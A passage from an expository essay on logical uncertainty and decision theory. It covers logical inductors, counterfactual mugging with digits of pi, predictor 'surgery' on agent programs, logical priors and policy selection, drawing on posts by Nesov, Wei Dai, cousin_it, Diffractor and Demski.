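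Because pseudorandomness is relative in this way, a sequence can look random to one party and be fully known to another. Someone with vastly more computing power could go through the Ackermann positions and list only those that hold a 7, so the frequency of sevens on his list would be 100 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, because no efficient weighting picks out the same positions. But the theorem doesn't help an agent who takes her statements from his list, because it applies only to sequences that an efficient program can write out. If the digits are as hard to predict as the example assumes, no efficient program can write out his list. She might price each of his statements at 10¢, as she would have in its original sequence, and he could make money by buying from her.

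The theorem also gives no guarantee about any single statement. It concerns the limit of an infinite sequence, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether they meet the criterion. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to become reasonable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a single bet on one digit, though someone facing that bet can still use the reasoning behind it.

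She also has to decide which sequence the digit belongs to. In an example adapted from the same paper, a claim about one output of a program belongs both to the sequence of claims about all the program's outputs and to the sequence of claims that this output is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Similarly, a digit of pi may belong both to the sequence of digits at Ackermann positions and to the sequence of digits that a particular stranger has offered to bet on. The first sequence may be pseudorandom with frequency one tenth while the second is not.

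Assigning the right probability to every statement in a sequence doesn't guarantee that the statements can serve as independent coin flips. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first statement is that a certain distant digit is even, the next ten all make this claim about a second digit, the next hundred about a third, and the next thousand about a fourth. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of one half. Suppose only the third of these digits is even. After 111 statements, 90 percent have been true, but after 1,111 only 9 percent have. If the digits are unpredictable, the fraction of true statements keeps swinging, so the sequence doesn't meet the definition of pseudorandomness above.

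To deal with such cases, they prove a more general theorem that considers only *patient* weightings. A patient weighting puts a limited total weight on the statements between any day and a suitably later day, by which time the earlier answers may be available. Long blocks of repeated statements then cannot dominate the average, and the price approaches 50¢. That price is correct for each statement taken alone, but if an agent used the thousand statements in the fourth block as a thousand coin tosses, expecting her wins and losses to even out, all her bets would depend on a single toss. She could notice this from the price of "both of these statements are true", which should be near 50¢ for two statements in the same block but would be 25¢ for two independent coins.

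### The hash game

An agent can also fail to treat an unresolved fact as one more case of a familiar kind. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* illustrates this with an easy game. The player sees a random-looking string *h* of 512 bits and presses a button marked 0 or 1. Whichever button she presses, she then sees a string *s* of 256 bits for which SHA512(*s*) = *h*. If she pressed 1, she also gets a dollar. SHA-512 is a hash function. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *h* to *s*. The strings don't affect the payment, so she should press 1 every time.

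There are 2<sup>512</sup> strings of 512 bits but only 2<sup>256</sup> possible values of *s*, so at most one string in 2<sup>256</sup>, or roughly one in 10<sup>77</sup>, could appear in this game. A player with unlimited computing power could recognise such a string by trying every *s*. Whoever runs the game knows *s* from the start, but to a player with ordinary resources, *h* looks like 512 tosses of a fair coin until she sees *s*.

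AIXI is an idealised learning agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable model that fits its history and gives more weight to simpler ones. The post's author expects it to settle on the model in which every *h* is the hash of some random *s* and button 1 pays a dollar, but says he has no proof. AIXI-tl, a version with limited resources, relies on programs that come with a proof that an action's expected reward, as AIXI would calculate it, is at least a certain amount.

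In the hundredth round, AIXI-tl has seen 99 strings and the *s* that produced each one. It has also seen the hundredth *h*, but not its *s*, and it can't prove that one exists, so it can't prove that the simple model fits its history. It can fall back on a model in which the first 99 strings were hashes and the hundredth is just random bits. But this model needs an exception for the hundredth round, and once such exceptions are allowed, other models become serious candidates. In one of them, the hundredth string is random and, in that round only, button 0 pays the dollar. Which of the two is simpler may depend on the programming language the agent uses to measure simplicity. Playing the round doesn't help, because by the time the agent has seen the hundredth *s*, it is facing the hundred-and-first *h* and needs an exception for that instead. If the wrong model is simpler in the agent's language,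 the agent may press 0 in round after round and never learn.

A commenter objected that the strings have nothing to do with the reward, so an agent that failed here would also fail if *h* and *s* were pure noise. The reply was that a reliable sign that the new string was not a hash would matter, because it would mean that the game had changed, and AIXI-tl behaves as if its failure to find a proof were such a sign. This seems right. If all the strings were noise, the simplest model would treat them as noise and need no exception for the current round. In the hash game, a model that treats the strings as noise has to account for 512 bits of *h* in every completed round, which the hash model can compute from *s*. An agent that favours simplicity would give the noise model almost no weight after even one round. Still, the argument is informal, and it establishes at most that AIXI-tl could fail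 in this way with an unlucky choice of language.

The player should assume that the new string is a hash like all the others. Logical inductors learn to make this kind of inference. An endless sequence of provable statements is pseudorandom with frequency 1, because any weighted average of their truth values is 1. If an efficient program can write out the statements, their prices approach $1 even when the inductor is far from being able to find the proofs. The hash game doesn't quite fit this case, because its strings come from outside and the player has no program that generates them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an inductor could also learn from observations, such as webcam images, but leave the details to later work.

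### What it takes

For a logical inductor to treat a determined signal as a chance event of probability *p*, the signal must be presented as the *n*th statement in a sequence that an efficient program can write out, and the axioms must prove or disprove each statement. No efficient weighting, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, may pick out a subsequence in which the long-run frequency of true statements differs from *p*. The position *n* must also be large enough for the price to have come close to *p*, but no general method can determine how large that is. If the statements come in correlated blocks, the frequency condition need only hold for patient weightings, but *p* is then the probability of each statement alone and does not justify treating the statements as independent.

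These conditions can hold even if someone else knows the answer. The person who presents the signal may have computed the answer long ago, and the price will still be near *p*. So before an agent relies on that price for a signal someone has given her, she needs a further reason to believe that they didn't choose the signal for its answer.

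## What a predictor imagines when the fact could not have been different

An agent can give even odds to a digit of pi, but counterfactual mugging also requires Omega to work out what she would have done if the digit had been different. With a physical coin, Omega can imagine it landing the other way and follow her reasoning from there. A digit of pi has only one possible value, so it isn't obvious what Omega should imagine.

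### Surgery on the agent's program

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin in his thought experiment with a digit of pi. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. As with heads in the original, an odd digit would have earned you $10,000 if Omega predicted that you would pay on an even one. If you consider odd and even equally likely, paying is still worth $4,950 on average.

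Most people think that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth couldn't be either way. Nesov considers this intuition false. To explain how Omega makes its forecast, he turns to the next digit, which is 5. This time the digit is odd, so you get $10,000 if you would have paid on an even one. Suppose you have decided to hand over $100 only if the digit is odd. If Pi(n) is a procedure that calculates the *n*th digit, your strategy is this program:

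`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")`

Someone with this strategy would refuse whenever Omega asked, and so shouldn't get the reward. But if Omega simply runs the program with *n* = 10,001, the digit is odd and the program pays $100. A direct forecast of your behaviour can't include a case where you find that the digit is even, because the digit is odd.

Nesov's Omega therefore alters the program before running it. It cuts out the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)), which would normally come out true, and writes "false" in its place:

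`if false then Give("$100")`

The altered program pays nothing, so you don't get the $10,000. Nesov calls this alteration surgery. He argues that we do the same whenever we ask how someone would have acted if a coin had landed differently, because we change what they know about the coin and leave the rest of their mind unchanged.

One commenter asked what would happen if the agent's program also contained the line "if a contradiction is provable, give $100". If Omega had to suppose that an odd digit was even, arithmetic would become contradictory and this line might trigger the payment. Nesov replied that the surgery introduces no contradiction, because Omega replaces the expression Pi(10000) with 7 rather than changing what Pi(10000) evaluates to. The result is a valid program that differs from the original.

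How Omega finds the right expression to cut is harder to explain. A coin toss reaches the agent as a single observation, but her knowledge of a digit could be anywhere in her program, and Nesov admits that it could be "written in obfuscated assembly". He answers that the problem identifies the right part, because when you talk about what you will do if the digit is even, you are talking about whatever in you works out its parity. Omega then knows what to look for, but still has no method for finding it in a program much longer than one line.

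Nesov also suggests avoiding false mathematics by treating the position of the digit as the random event. Omega asked about position 10,001, and it imagines having asked about position 10,000 instead. The program then calculates the parity of the digit there and correctly finds that it is even. This can replace a coin toss only if Omega picked the position in a suitably random way.

### Being even and being told "even"

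In reply, Wei Dai asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th digit of pi" with "the 10,000th positive integer", or just with "0". If not, what is special about pi? If so, how does Omega work out what Nesov would do if 0 were odd? Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. He argued that what you know about a distant digit is independent of most of your other knowledge, so Omega can change it without disturbing much. The fact that 1 is odd affects far more of what you know, so changing it would be much harder, but he trusted that the idea would extend to such cases.

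On further thought, Dai decided that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. Whatever answer Omega arrives at is more or less arbitrary and depends on the details of Omega's program. If you knew those details, and the reward was large enough, you would rewrite your own program so that Omega's procedure gave the answer that earned you the money. Dai concluded that any agent could face an Omega that gave it a reason to change how it decides, so no way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if it has to handle such problems.

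He contrasted this with an Omega that asks what you would do if it *told* you that the digit was even. This question does have an objective answer, which Omega finds by giving your program the message "the digit is even" and seeing what it does. The program still runs even if the message is false.

The two questions differ when the agent can check the digit. In the discussion under *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, jacobt imagined an agent who verifies the digit before she decides whether to pay. If the digit is odd, Omega has to ask what she would have done if it had been even *and she had verified this*. But anyone who verified it would have found that it was odd. If she doesn't verify the digit, the problem is well defined, because Omega can lie to her about it.

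Dai also suggested that the agent might be uncertain about her own program, an idea that doesn't require mathematical truths to be different. When she calculates the digit's parity, she can't tell whether the result is correct or whether she is inside Omega's simulation, running on altered code. She should then act as if she didn't know the digit, so she pays. Dai said he hadn't worked out the details. Nesov preferred to say that she knows what her program is but not what it will do, and that she can consider different answers to a calculation until she finishes it. On Dai's account, she has a reason to distrust her calculation only if Omega's changes to her code would have affected it.

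### Preferring the shorter proof

Another participant in the thread answered jacobt with a rule that Omega could follow. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are then both provable, since anything follows from a false assumption, but one proof may be much shorter than the other. If the agent's program says to pay on an even digit, we can prove that she pays by assuming the digit is even and following the program for a few steps. To prove that she doesn't pay, we have to calculate the millionth digit and show that it is odd, which contradicts the assumption. Under the rule, Omega believes the conclusion with the shorter proof, in this case that she would pay. The rule can also handle an agent who checks the digit, provided there is a short proof that her method is correct. Omega can then assume that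 the digit is even and conclude that she would have found it to be even.

The objection to the rule is that it makes the agent's reward depend on how hard the digit is to calculate. Any proof that the digit is odd can be extended in a few steps to a proof that she wouldn't pay if it were even. She therefore gets the money only if the proof that she pays is much shorter than the shortest proof that the digit is odd. If mathematicians discovered a very quick way to prove the digit's parity, she might lose the reward even though she hadn't changed.

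Someone replied in the thread that a logical coin may have to be a fact harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. This would also answer Dai's question about 0. It couldn't serve as a coin, because hardly anything about an agent has a shorter proof than the fact that 0 is even. I think this reply is right about what the rule needs, but it means whether a digit can serve as a coin depends on how complicated the agent is.

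*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) gives a reason for favouring short proofs. Some proofs about what an agent's action would lead to are "spurious", meaning that they simulate the whole agent, establish that she doesn't take the action, and derive an absurdity from the assumption that she does. "Natural" proofs don't need the full simulation, so they tend to be shorter. The post also suggests a way to turn proof lengths into probabilities. If rival conclusions have proofs of lengths L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a proof of length L has weight P(L), the first conclusion gets a probability of P(L<sub>1</sub>) / (P(L<sub>1</sub>) + P(L<sub>2</sub>) + …). For example, if each extra symbol halves the weight, a conclusion whose proof is ten symbols shorter than its only rival's is 1,024 times as probable.

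But the shorter proof can be the spurious one. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that a much shorter proof always identifies a genuine consequence of the assumption, and a contributor called Sam refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His agent has two possible actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 would yield 10. Since mathematicians almost universally believe that arithmetic is consistent, the natural view is that action 1 would yield 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that it would yield 0:

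1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have succeeded, so arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10.
2. Arithmetic can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves that the payoff is 10, which implies that arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like this can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So arithmetic is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

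If the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, arithmetic can also prove that action 1 yields 10, but that proof is much longer. Sam thinks the problem is that the short proof works backwards, from the action to the search that caused it. When we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we normally keep the causes of the action fixed and consider only its effects.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding the consistency of arithmetic to the assumptions. This gives the right answer in Sam's example, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to the new version too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, but the resulting values don't always behave like probabilities. For example, suppose exactly one of four events will happen. For each set of three events, the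 method's rules appear to allow a value of about one half for the statement that one of them will happen. The four values then add up to about 2, but probabilities would have to add up to 3.

Others doubt that Omega needs a rule of this kind. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes erasing some of the agent's information and asking what she would do without it. For a digit of pi, this could mean imagining her before she had calculated it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a subjectivist view that people have made a mistake by looking too hard for a correct procedure. If no correct procedure exists, an agent has to know what her particular Omega does, as Dai said.

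### An agent that already knows the digit

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Abram Demski, the pseudonymous contributor Diffractor considers how a capable reasoner would respond to an offer from Omega. The reasoner is a universal inductor, which is related to a logical inductor but learns by conditioning on statements instead of observing the output of a deductive process. The offer depends on a distant binary digit of a mathematical constant. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the reasoner for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the reasoner $2, provided the reasoner would have paid on a 0.

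The inductor has already processed the first digits of the constant's expansion. Diffractor argues that if there are enough of them, the inductor assigns a high probability to the true value of the distant digit. If that digit is 1, a policy of paying on a 0 is worth about $2, because the agent expects to get the reward and never have to pay. If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses to pay.

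Now suppose the digit really is 1, and Omega imagines asking for the dollar. If the imagined agent still calculates that the digit is 1, it can recognise that it is in an imagined case. Paying there costs no real money, so it pays, and the real agent gets $2. This is better than always paying, as long as Omega leaves the agent's calculation alone. The expected values, with even odds on the digit, are:

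| Policy | Omega leaves the calculation alone | Omega alters the calculation too |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the calculation contradicts Omega | $1.00 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Diffractor argues that Omega would find it surprisingly hard to alter a universal inductor's calculation of the digit. One would expect Omega to do so, because a correct calculation would give 0 in a world where the digit was 0. But the inductor's probabilities come from a huge collection of traders, which calculate digits in every way that an efficient program can. Some use well-known algorithms, and others use algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, and some check themselves and report an error if anything has changed. To change the digit consistently, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, then everything connected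 with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

Omega could instead alter only the most obvious calculations. An agent that knew which ones Omega would alter could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its probabilities showed signs of this tampering. But this works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. Omega might reason instead that if the digit had been 0, the agent would have found this out before the game and rewritten itself to refuse. If Omega reasons this way, the agent gets nothing.

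Diffractor compares two inductors, A and B, when the digit is really 1. Most of A's traders calculate the digit in obscure ways that Omega's surgery misses, while the surgery changes most of B's. When Omega imagines a 0, A still believes the digit is 1 and pays, but B believes it is 0 and refuses. So A gets the reward and B doesn't, although they may give the same answers to everything they could actually encounter. Diffractor considers this unfair because Omega is rewarding "the ritual of cognition" instead of what the agent does.

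This is also a problem for UDT1.1, whose formula assumes that each map from inputs to outputs has a definite payoff in each possible world. That assumption holds if Omega only tells the agent something, because the message is an input. It can fail if Omega operates on the agent's program, because two agents with the same map can then get different payoffs.

Diffractor concludes that these problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds. This is convincing for an agent who could get the reward. If the digit is 1, she can actually receive the $2, so she has an ordinary reason to want Omega's simulation to pay. She doesn't have to care what happens in a world where the digit is 0.

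Diffractor's argument is less convincing for an agent who knows that the digit is 0 and is asked for a real dollar. Nothing Omega computes about her can now earn her money from this digit. Diffractor's inductor refuses, but an agent who still judges policies by her original even odds would pay, because she still gives weight to a world she knows is impossible. The argument explains why the inductor can ignore that world, but it doesn't establish that the other agent is wrong to care about it.

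Diffractor also says that the imagined cases "don't exist", but the examples don't justify going that far. Nesov's one-line program has a definite altered version, and if Omega announced exactly which expression it would replace, the problem would be definite too. The examples do support Dai's point that a complicated agent can be altered in many different ways, and that mathematics doesn't determine which is correct.

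### Looking at another bit first

An agent who can't be sure how much Omega will change has to decide how much to find out before she chooses a policy. Diffractor gives a small example that doesn't involve impossible mathematics. The first of two random bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it with probability 0.75. Omega plays the same game as before with the second bit. It asks for $1 if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1, it gives $2 to an agent who would have paid on a 0. The agent may look at the first bit before she chooses her policy.

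If she ignores the first bit and always pays, she gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. Suppose instead that she pays only when the first bit is 1. Her average payoff then depends on what Omega imagines when the second bit is 1. Omega has to imagine that bit as a 0, and it may or may not change the first bit accordingly.

| First bit | Second bit | Probability | Result if Omega keeps the first bit | Result if Omega always imagines the first bit as 0 |
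|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.375 | +$2 | $0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −$1 | −$1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | $0 | $0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | $0 | $0 |
| | | **Average** | **$0.625** | **−$0.125** |

If Omega imagines the first bit as it actually was, looking at that bit is worth an extra 12.5¢ to the agent. When the bit is 1, the second bit is probably 1 too, so being willing to pay will probably earn her the reward. When it is 0, she will probably be asked to pay, so she does better to refuse. But if Omega always imagines the first bit as 0, it always imagines her refusing. She then never gets the reward, and she still loses a dollar whenever the first bit is 1 and the second is 0.

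Diffractor says that against this second kind of Omega, the agent should choose her policy before she looks at the first bit. The policy can still depend on that bit, and the best one from the prior is to pay only when it is *0*. Omega then always imagines her paying, so she gets $2 whenever the second bit is 1, and she pays only when both bits are 0. Her average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.375 × 1 = $0.625. If she looked first and updated, then on seeing a 0 she would expect paying to be worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, and she would refuse. Omega would foresee this, so she would never get a reward.

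The first kind of Omega illustrates a more general result. Let *x* be what the agent can learn beforehand, *y* the event that Omega imagines differently, and R(*f*, *y*) the reward for policy *f*, where *f* covers only what she does about *y*. Then

E<sub>x</sub>[max<sub>f</sub> E(R(*f*, *y*) | *x*)] ≥ max<sub>f</sub> E(R(*f*, *y*)).

On the left, she learns *x* before picking the best policy, while on the right she picks one policy without knowing *x*. The left side can't be smaller, because whatever she learns, she can still use the policy she would have picked without knowing *x*. This is the standard proof that information never hurts, with policies in place of actions. It requires that the reward not depend on what she would have done if *x* had been different, which isn't true in Alice's card game.

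An agent can therefore count on gaining from learning a signal before she chooses her policy only if that signal stays the same in the case the predictor imagines. Diffractor suggests that the same is true of mathematical facts, so an agent should first use every fact that Omega's surgery leaves unchanged and then choose a policy for the rest. The proof relies on ordinary probability so, as Diffractor notes, it doesn't quite cover logical induction. The agent would also need to know which facts the surgery leaves unchanged. If Omega changes a digit of pi but not the output of an obscure program that calculates it, she can safely use that output, but if Omega changes both, she may lose the reward by using it.

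## Whether to keep the old probabilities after computing the answer

Once an agent has worked out that the digit is even, she knows that paying Omega can't earn her anything. The main argument for paying anyway starts from an earlier moment, when she couldn't yet calculate the digit but had to decide how a more capable agent would act for her.

### Writing a successor

The contributor cousin_it made this argument in 2012, in the post that opens *should logical probabilities be updateless too*. An AI has to write another program, its successor, which will play counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The stakes are the same as in Nesov's version, with $100 to pay if the digit is even and $10,000 to win if it is odd, and the AI keeps whatever the successor wins. The argument then runs:

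1. The AI can't calculate the digit and gives odd and even a probability of one half each.
2. The successor will have enough computing power to calculate it.
3. All that matters about the successor in this game is whether it pays when asked, so writing it means choosing yes or no.
4. Choosing yes has the same results as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
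5. An AI that is willing to bet on digits it hasn't calculated accepts this bet, which is worth $4,950 on average.
6. So the AI writes a successor that pays, even when the successor finds it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4.

To work out what the AI itself should do if it later gets a faster computer, we also have to assume *reflective consistency*, the requirement that an agent shouldn't want to replace itself with one that decides differently. An AI that would refuse to pay after calculating the digit would want, beforehand, to turn itself into one that pays, so a reflectively consistent AI must pay too. According to cousin_it, it would need a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities over mathematical statements that it fixes before it can do the calculations and keeps using to choose policies. It would keep giving weight to worlds that it knows to be impossible, which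 cousin_it found startling.

Critics object to different steps of the argument. jacobt denies that writing a successor that pays amounts to taking a bet. He thinks there is no fact about what a successor that checks the digit would do if an odd digit were even. Another commenter thinks the bet leaves out how Omega came to use this digit. A third questions whether the AI would start out ignorant, arguing that if the fact were as simple for the AI as 1 = 1, it would have seen the answer in advance and wouldn't have committed to paying.

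The last point narrows the argument without refuting it, but the narrower version has a strange consequence. Even if two programs can compute the same digit equally easily, it may imply that one should pay and the other should refuse because one program's maker had a slower computer.

One commenter in the thread accepted everything about the successor but denied that the AI should keep its old probabilities for its own use. In ordinary updateless reasoning, an observation tells an agent where she is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. If she sees tails, she learns that she is in a tails world, but the heads worlds are still in the collection. Calculating a digit changes her view of what the collection contains, which gives her a reason to re-evaluate her whole strategy. The commenter leaned towards refusing, but didn't know how an agent should weigh her earlier view of a strategy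 against her later one.

In reply to another critic, cousin_it wrote that a logical prior is very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Wei Dai was asking which decision theory to follow, which seems much harder. The argument is convincing about which AI to write. It answers Wei Dai's question only for someone who already thinks an agent should act as her earlier self would have programmed her to, and causal decision theorists have always rejected that.

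### Paperclips for staples

Dai's own problem, which prompted cousin_it's post, involves a bargain. Omega makes a universe and uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of two agents controls it. One is a paperclip maximiser, which wants only as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants only staples.

| Digit | Who gets control | Result of keeping control | Result of handing it over |
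|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips | 10<sup>20</sup> staples |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10<sup>10</sup> staples | 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips |

The paperclip maximiser controls the universe and has checked that the digit is odd. The staple maximiser now asks it to hand over control, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should do so. At even odds, that agreement yields an expected 0.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips, while keeping control yields only 0.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. The agreement is ten billion times better under the prior, but honouring it now means there will be no paperclips.

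A simple argument for refusing is that the staple maximiser has nothing to offer, because it could have handed over a universe only if the digit had been even. But if winners always reason this way, calculating the digit makes both parties worse off than they could have expected to be. Each could hope for an agreement worth 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> of its favourite item before the calculation, whereas afterwards one gets 10<sup>10</sup> and the other gets none.

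A commenter on cousin_it's post thought the paperclip maximiser should hand over control for a reason unrelated to logical uncertainty. Omega presumably plays such games in many universes, and the roles are reversed in about half of them. A paperclip maximiser that cooperates can expect staple maximisers elsewhere to do the same and make plenty of paperclips. That would be a good reason to cooperate only if the staple maximisers do reciprocate. If Omega plays the game once, with one digit, the paperclip maximiser has to decide whether a promise it would have made before knowing the digit still binds it.

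### A prior over theories that may be false

An agent with a logical prior shouldn't ignore what it calculates. If someone offers it a straight bet on a digit and gives it time to think, it should calculate the digit and bet on it. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in September 2013, cousin_it and Paul Christiano looked for an algorithm that would do this and still pay in the mugging. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes their attempts.

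They wanted to spread probability over *theories*, or sets of axioms, including some whose contradictions nobody has found yet. One theory might be Peano arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another Peano arithmetic plus the claim that it is odd. One of these is inconsistent, but finding out which takes a long calculation.

The first attempt was to build theories one axiom at a time, choosing at random between each statement and its negation and rejecting only choices that led to a contradiction with a short proof. This process can get stuck because both choices may lead to such a contradiction. The second attempt was to score each theory by the share of consistency checks it passes, and to count B as a consequence of A if adding B to A doesn't lower the best available score. Under this definition, Peano arithmetic implies both that it is consistent and that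 it isn't, because either claim can be added without creating a contradiction.

The third construction doesn't require theories to be consistent. It picks a theory at random, according to the agent's weights, and then generates a random proof from its axioms, with the chance of each proof depending on its length. It keeps only valid proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes action *a*, the utility is *u*". The probability of *u* given *a* is the share of proofs about *a* that end in *u*. An inconsistent theory can prove that an action yields any utility, but if the contradiction takes a long proof to reach, conclusions that depend on it rarely turn up.

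An agent that used these probabilities to choose an action would still accept a straight bet without calculating the digit, since it gives equal weight to odd and even. The final algorithm, called UDT1.5, therefore chooses a *program* to run, an idea it takes from a version of updateless theory that Dai had proposed under the name UDT2. It looks for the program with the highest expected utility, runs it, and returns its answer. Suppose the straight bet has the same stakes as the mugging, so it pays $10,000 on an odd digit and costs $100 on an even one. With equal weights on the two theories, the programs compare like this:

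| Program | Value in the straight bet | Value in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes without calculating | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate, and say no if the digit is even | $5,000 | $0 |

In the straight bet, calculating the digit saves $100 whenever the digit is even. Refusing to pay on an even digit also saves $100 in the mugging, but a program that does so gets no reward when the digit is odd. UDT1.5 therefore calculates the digit before deciding on the bet, but pays Omega in the mugging.

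These values assume that a program that calculates the digit would find it even under one theory and odd under the other, although anyone who ran the calculation would get the same answer under both. But a proof that includes the whole calculation is long, so it gets little weight compared with a short proof that the program calculates correctly and must therefore agree with the theory's axiom. A faster computer doesn't shorten any proofs, so an agent that keeps its weights still pays after it can calculate the digit easily. The method might stop working if the digit had a short calculation.

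cousin_it chose the name UDT1.5 to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might be wrong. The post doesn't prove that the algorithm behaves well in general, and it claims success only "given a suitable prior". It leaves open how an agent should choose its weights.

### How long to think before choosing

The programs in the table are simple, but an agent may need to hand control to a program that will know much more than she does. In a game with a physical coin, she can list every possible observation and write down what to do after each. But she can't list everything a better reasoner might work out, so she has to choose a program without fully understanding what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem of directing a more powerful agent *robust delegation*.

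In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes a way to delegate using a logical inductor, the reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. To make a decision at stage *n*, the agent first runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*). She uses the prices from that stage to choose a policy, a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action. Then she runs the inductor to stage *n* and follows the policy. In the mugging, odd and even are about equally likely at the early prices, so she chooses a policy of paying and follows it even after she learns the digit. Demski argues that the agent eventually pays with this method, as long as the digit is too hard for the inductor to calculate by stage *f*(*n*).

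Choosing *f* is difficult because an agent that waits too long may learn something that removes its reason to commit. Demski gives the example of an agent whose creator ran its program only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It therefore chooses to plant flowers if it picks a policy before knowing whether it exists, but it may see no reason to do so if it already knows.

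Choosing a policy too early is also dangerous, because the first prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything, and a policy that looks good at those prices may be terrible. A slower-growing *f* lets the agent pay when the coin is easier to calculate, but also makes her take wilder possibilities seriously. Demski described policy selection as "just a dirty trick" and had no principle for choosing *f*.

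In the comments on his later post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks how many heuristics an agent may use when the coin flip is replaced by whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because a certain number near 10<sup>100</sup> isn't prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been. Before she tries any divisors, the agent gives the number about one chance in 230 of being prime, so paying loses about $56 on average. If she first notices that the number is odd, the chance doubles and the average loss falls to about $12. If she also checks that it isn't divisible by 3, paying gains about $32 on average. With a full test, she would learn that the number isn't prime. Whether she should pay depends on where she stops, and none of these stopping points is obviously right.

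A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* modelled the problem with proofs. An agent searches for short proofs, Omega searches for medium-length ones, and only a long proof can show how the coin lands. The agent finds a short proof that paying costs $100 on one side of the coin and earns $10,000 on the other. It finds nothing better for refusing, so it pays. But it doesn't know that refusing would earn nothing, because as far as it knows, a medium-length proof might show how the coin lands. Omega could then prove that *any* agent would pay in the impossible case, and would reward them all. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to work out how the coin lands is also too weak to prove that this is hard to work out. Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof, because it could guess that a coin is hard to work out from experience or from the assumptions used in cryptography.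 That seems right, but the inductor would need time to learn this, and the agent has to choose its policy before the inductor learns too much.

Adding more stages doesn't remove the problem. Someone suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the stage that chooses the policy. A reply pointed out that this adds protection against learning too much but also gives the worst beliefs more influence. Its writer thought no general solution was possible, because an agent would have to know what she wanted to learn before learning it. People could still find a choice of *f* that works well in the situations they face.

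Demski had also tried to do without an early prior. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), he has the agent compare strategies by their average payoff over an endless sequence of similar problems. If the problems use successive digits of pi and half of those digits are even, always paying earns an average of $4,950. Even an agent that can calculate every digit can see that paying is the better strategy on average. But if the sequence contains only even digits, paying loses $100 every time. Demski acknowledges that the sequence plays much the same role as a prior, so the agent still has to choose one.

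### Who receives the gain

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits when an agent judges her policy from an earlier position. Demski's example of *all-upside* updatelessness is a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The player has more computing power than the predictor, so she can work out exactly what it forecast. If she does this before deciding, she takes both boxes, because the forecast can no longer change. The predictor expects this and leaves the second box empty. If she instead decides to take only the second box, using a calculation simple enough for the predictor to follow, she finds the million there. She is richer in the same situation in which she makes the choice, and we can see this without knowing her prior.

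Counterfactual mugging involves what Demski calls *mixed-upside* updatelessness, because the gain from paying goes to a possible version of the payer that she no longer believes exists. How good the exchange looks depends entirely on which probabilities she uses to judge it. Demski suggests one mechanism for all-upside cases, where he hopes for strong guarantees, and another for mixed-upside cases, where some compromise may be unavoidable.

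This distinction weakens the case for a logical prior. An agent could take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor because she recognises that this is the better strategy, without giving any lasting weight to impossible arithmetic. She needs the old probabilities only when she has to trade a loss in the actual world for a gain in another.

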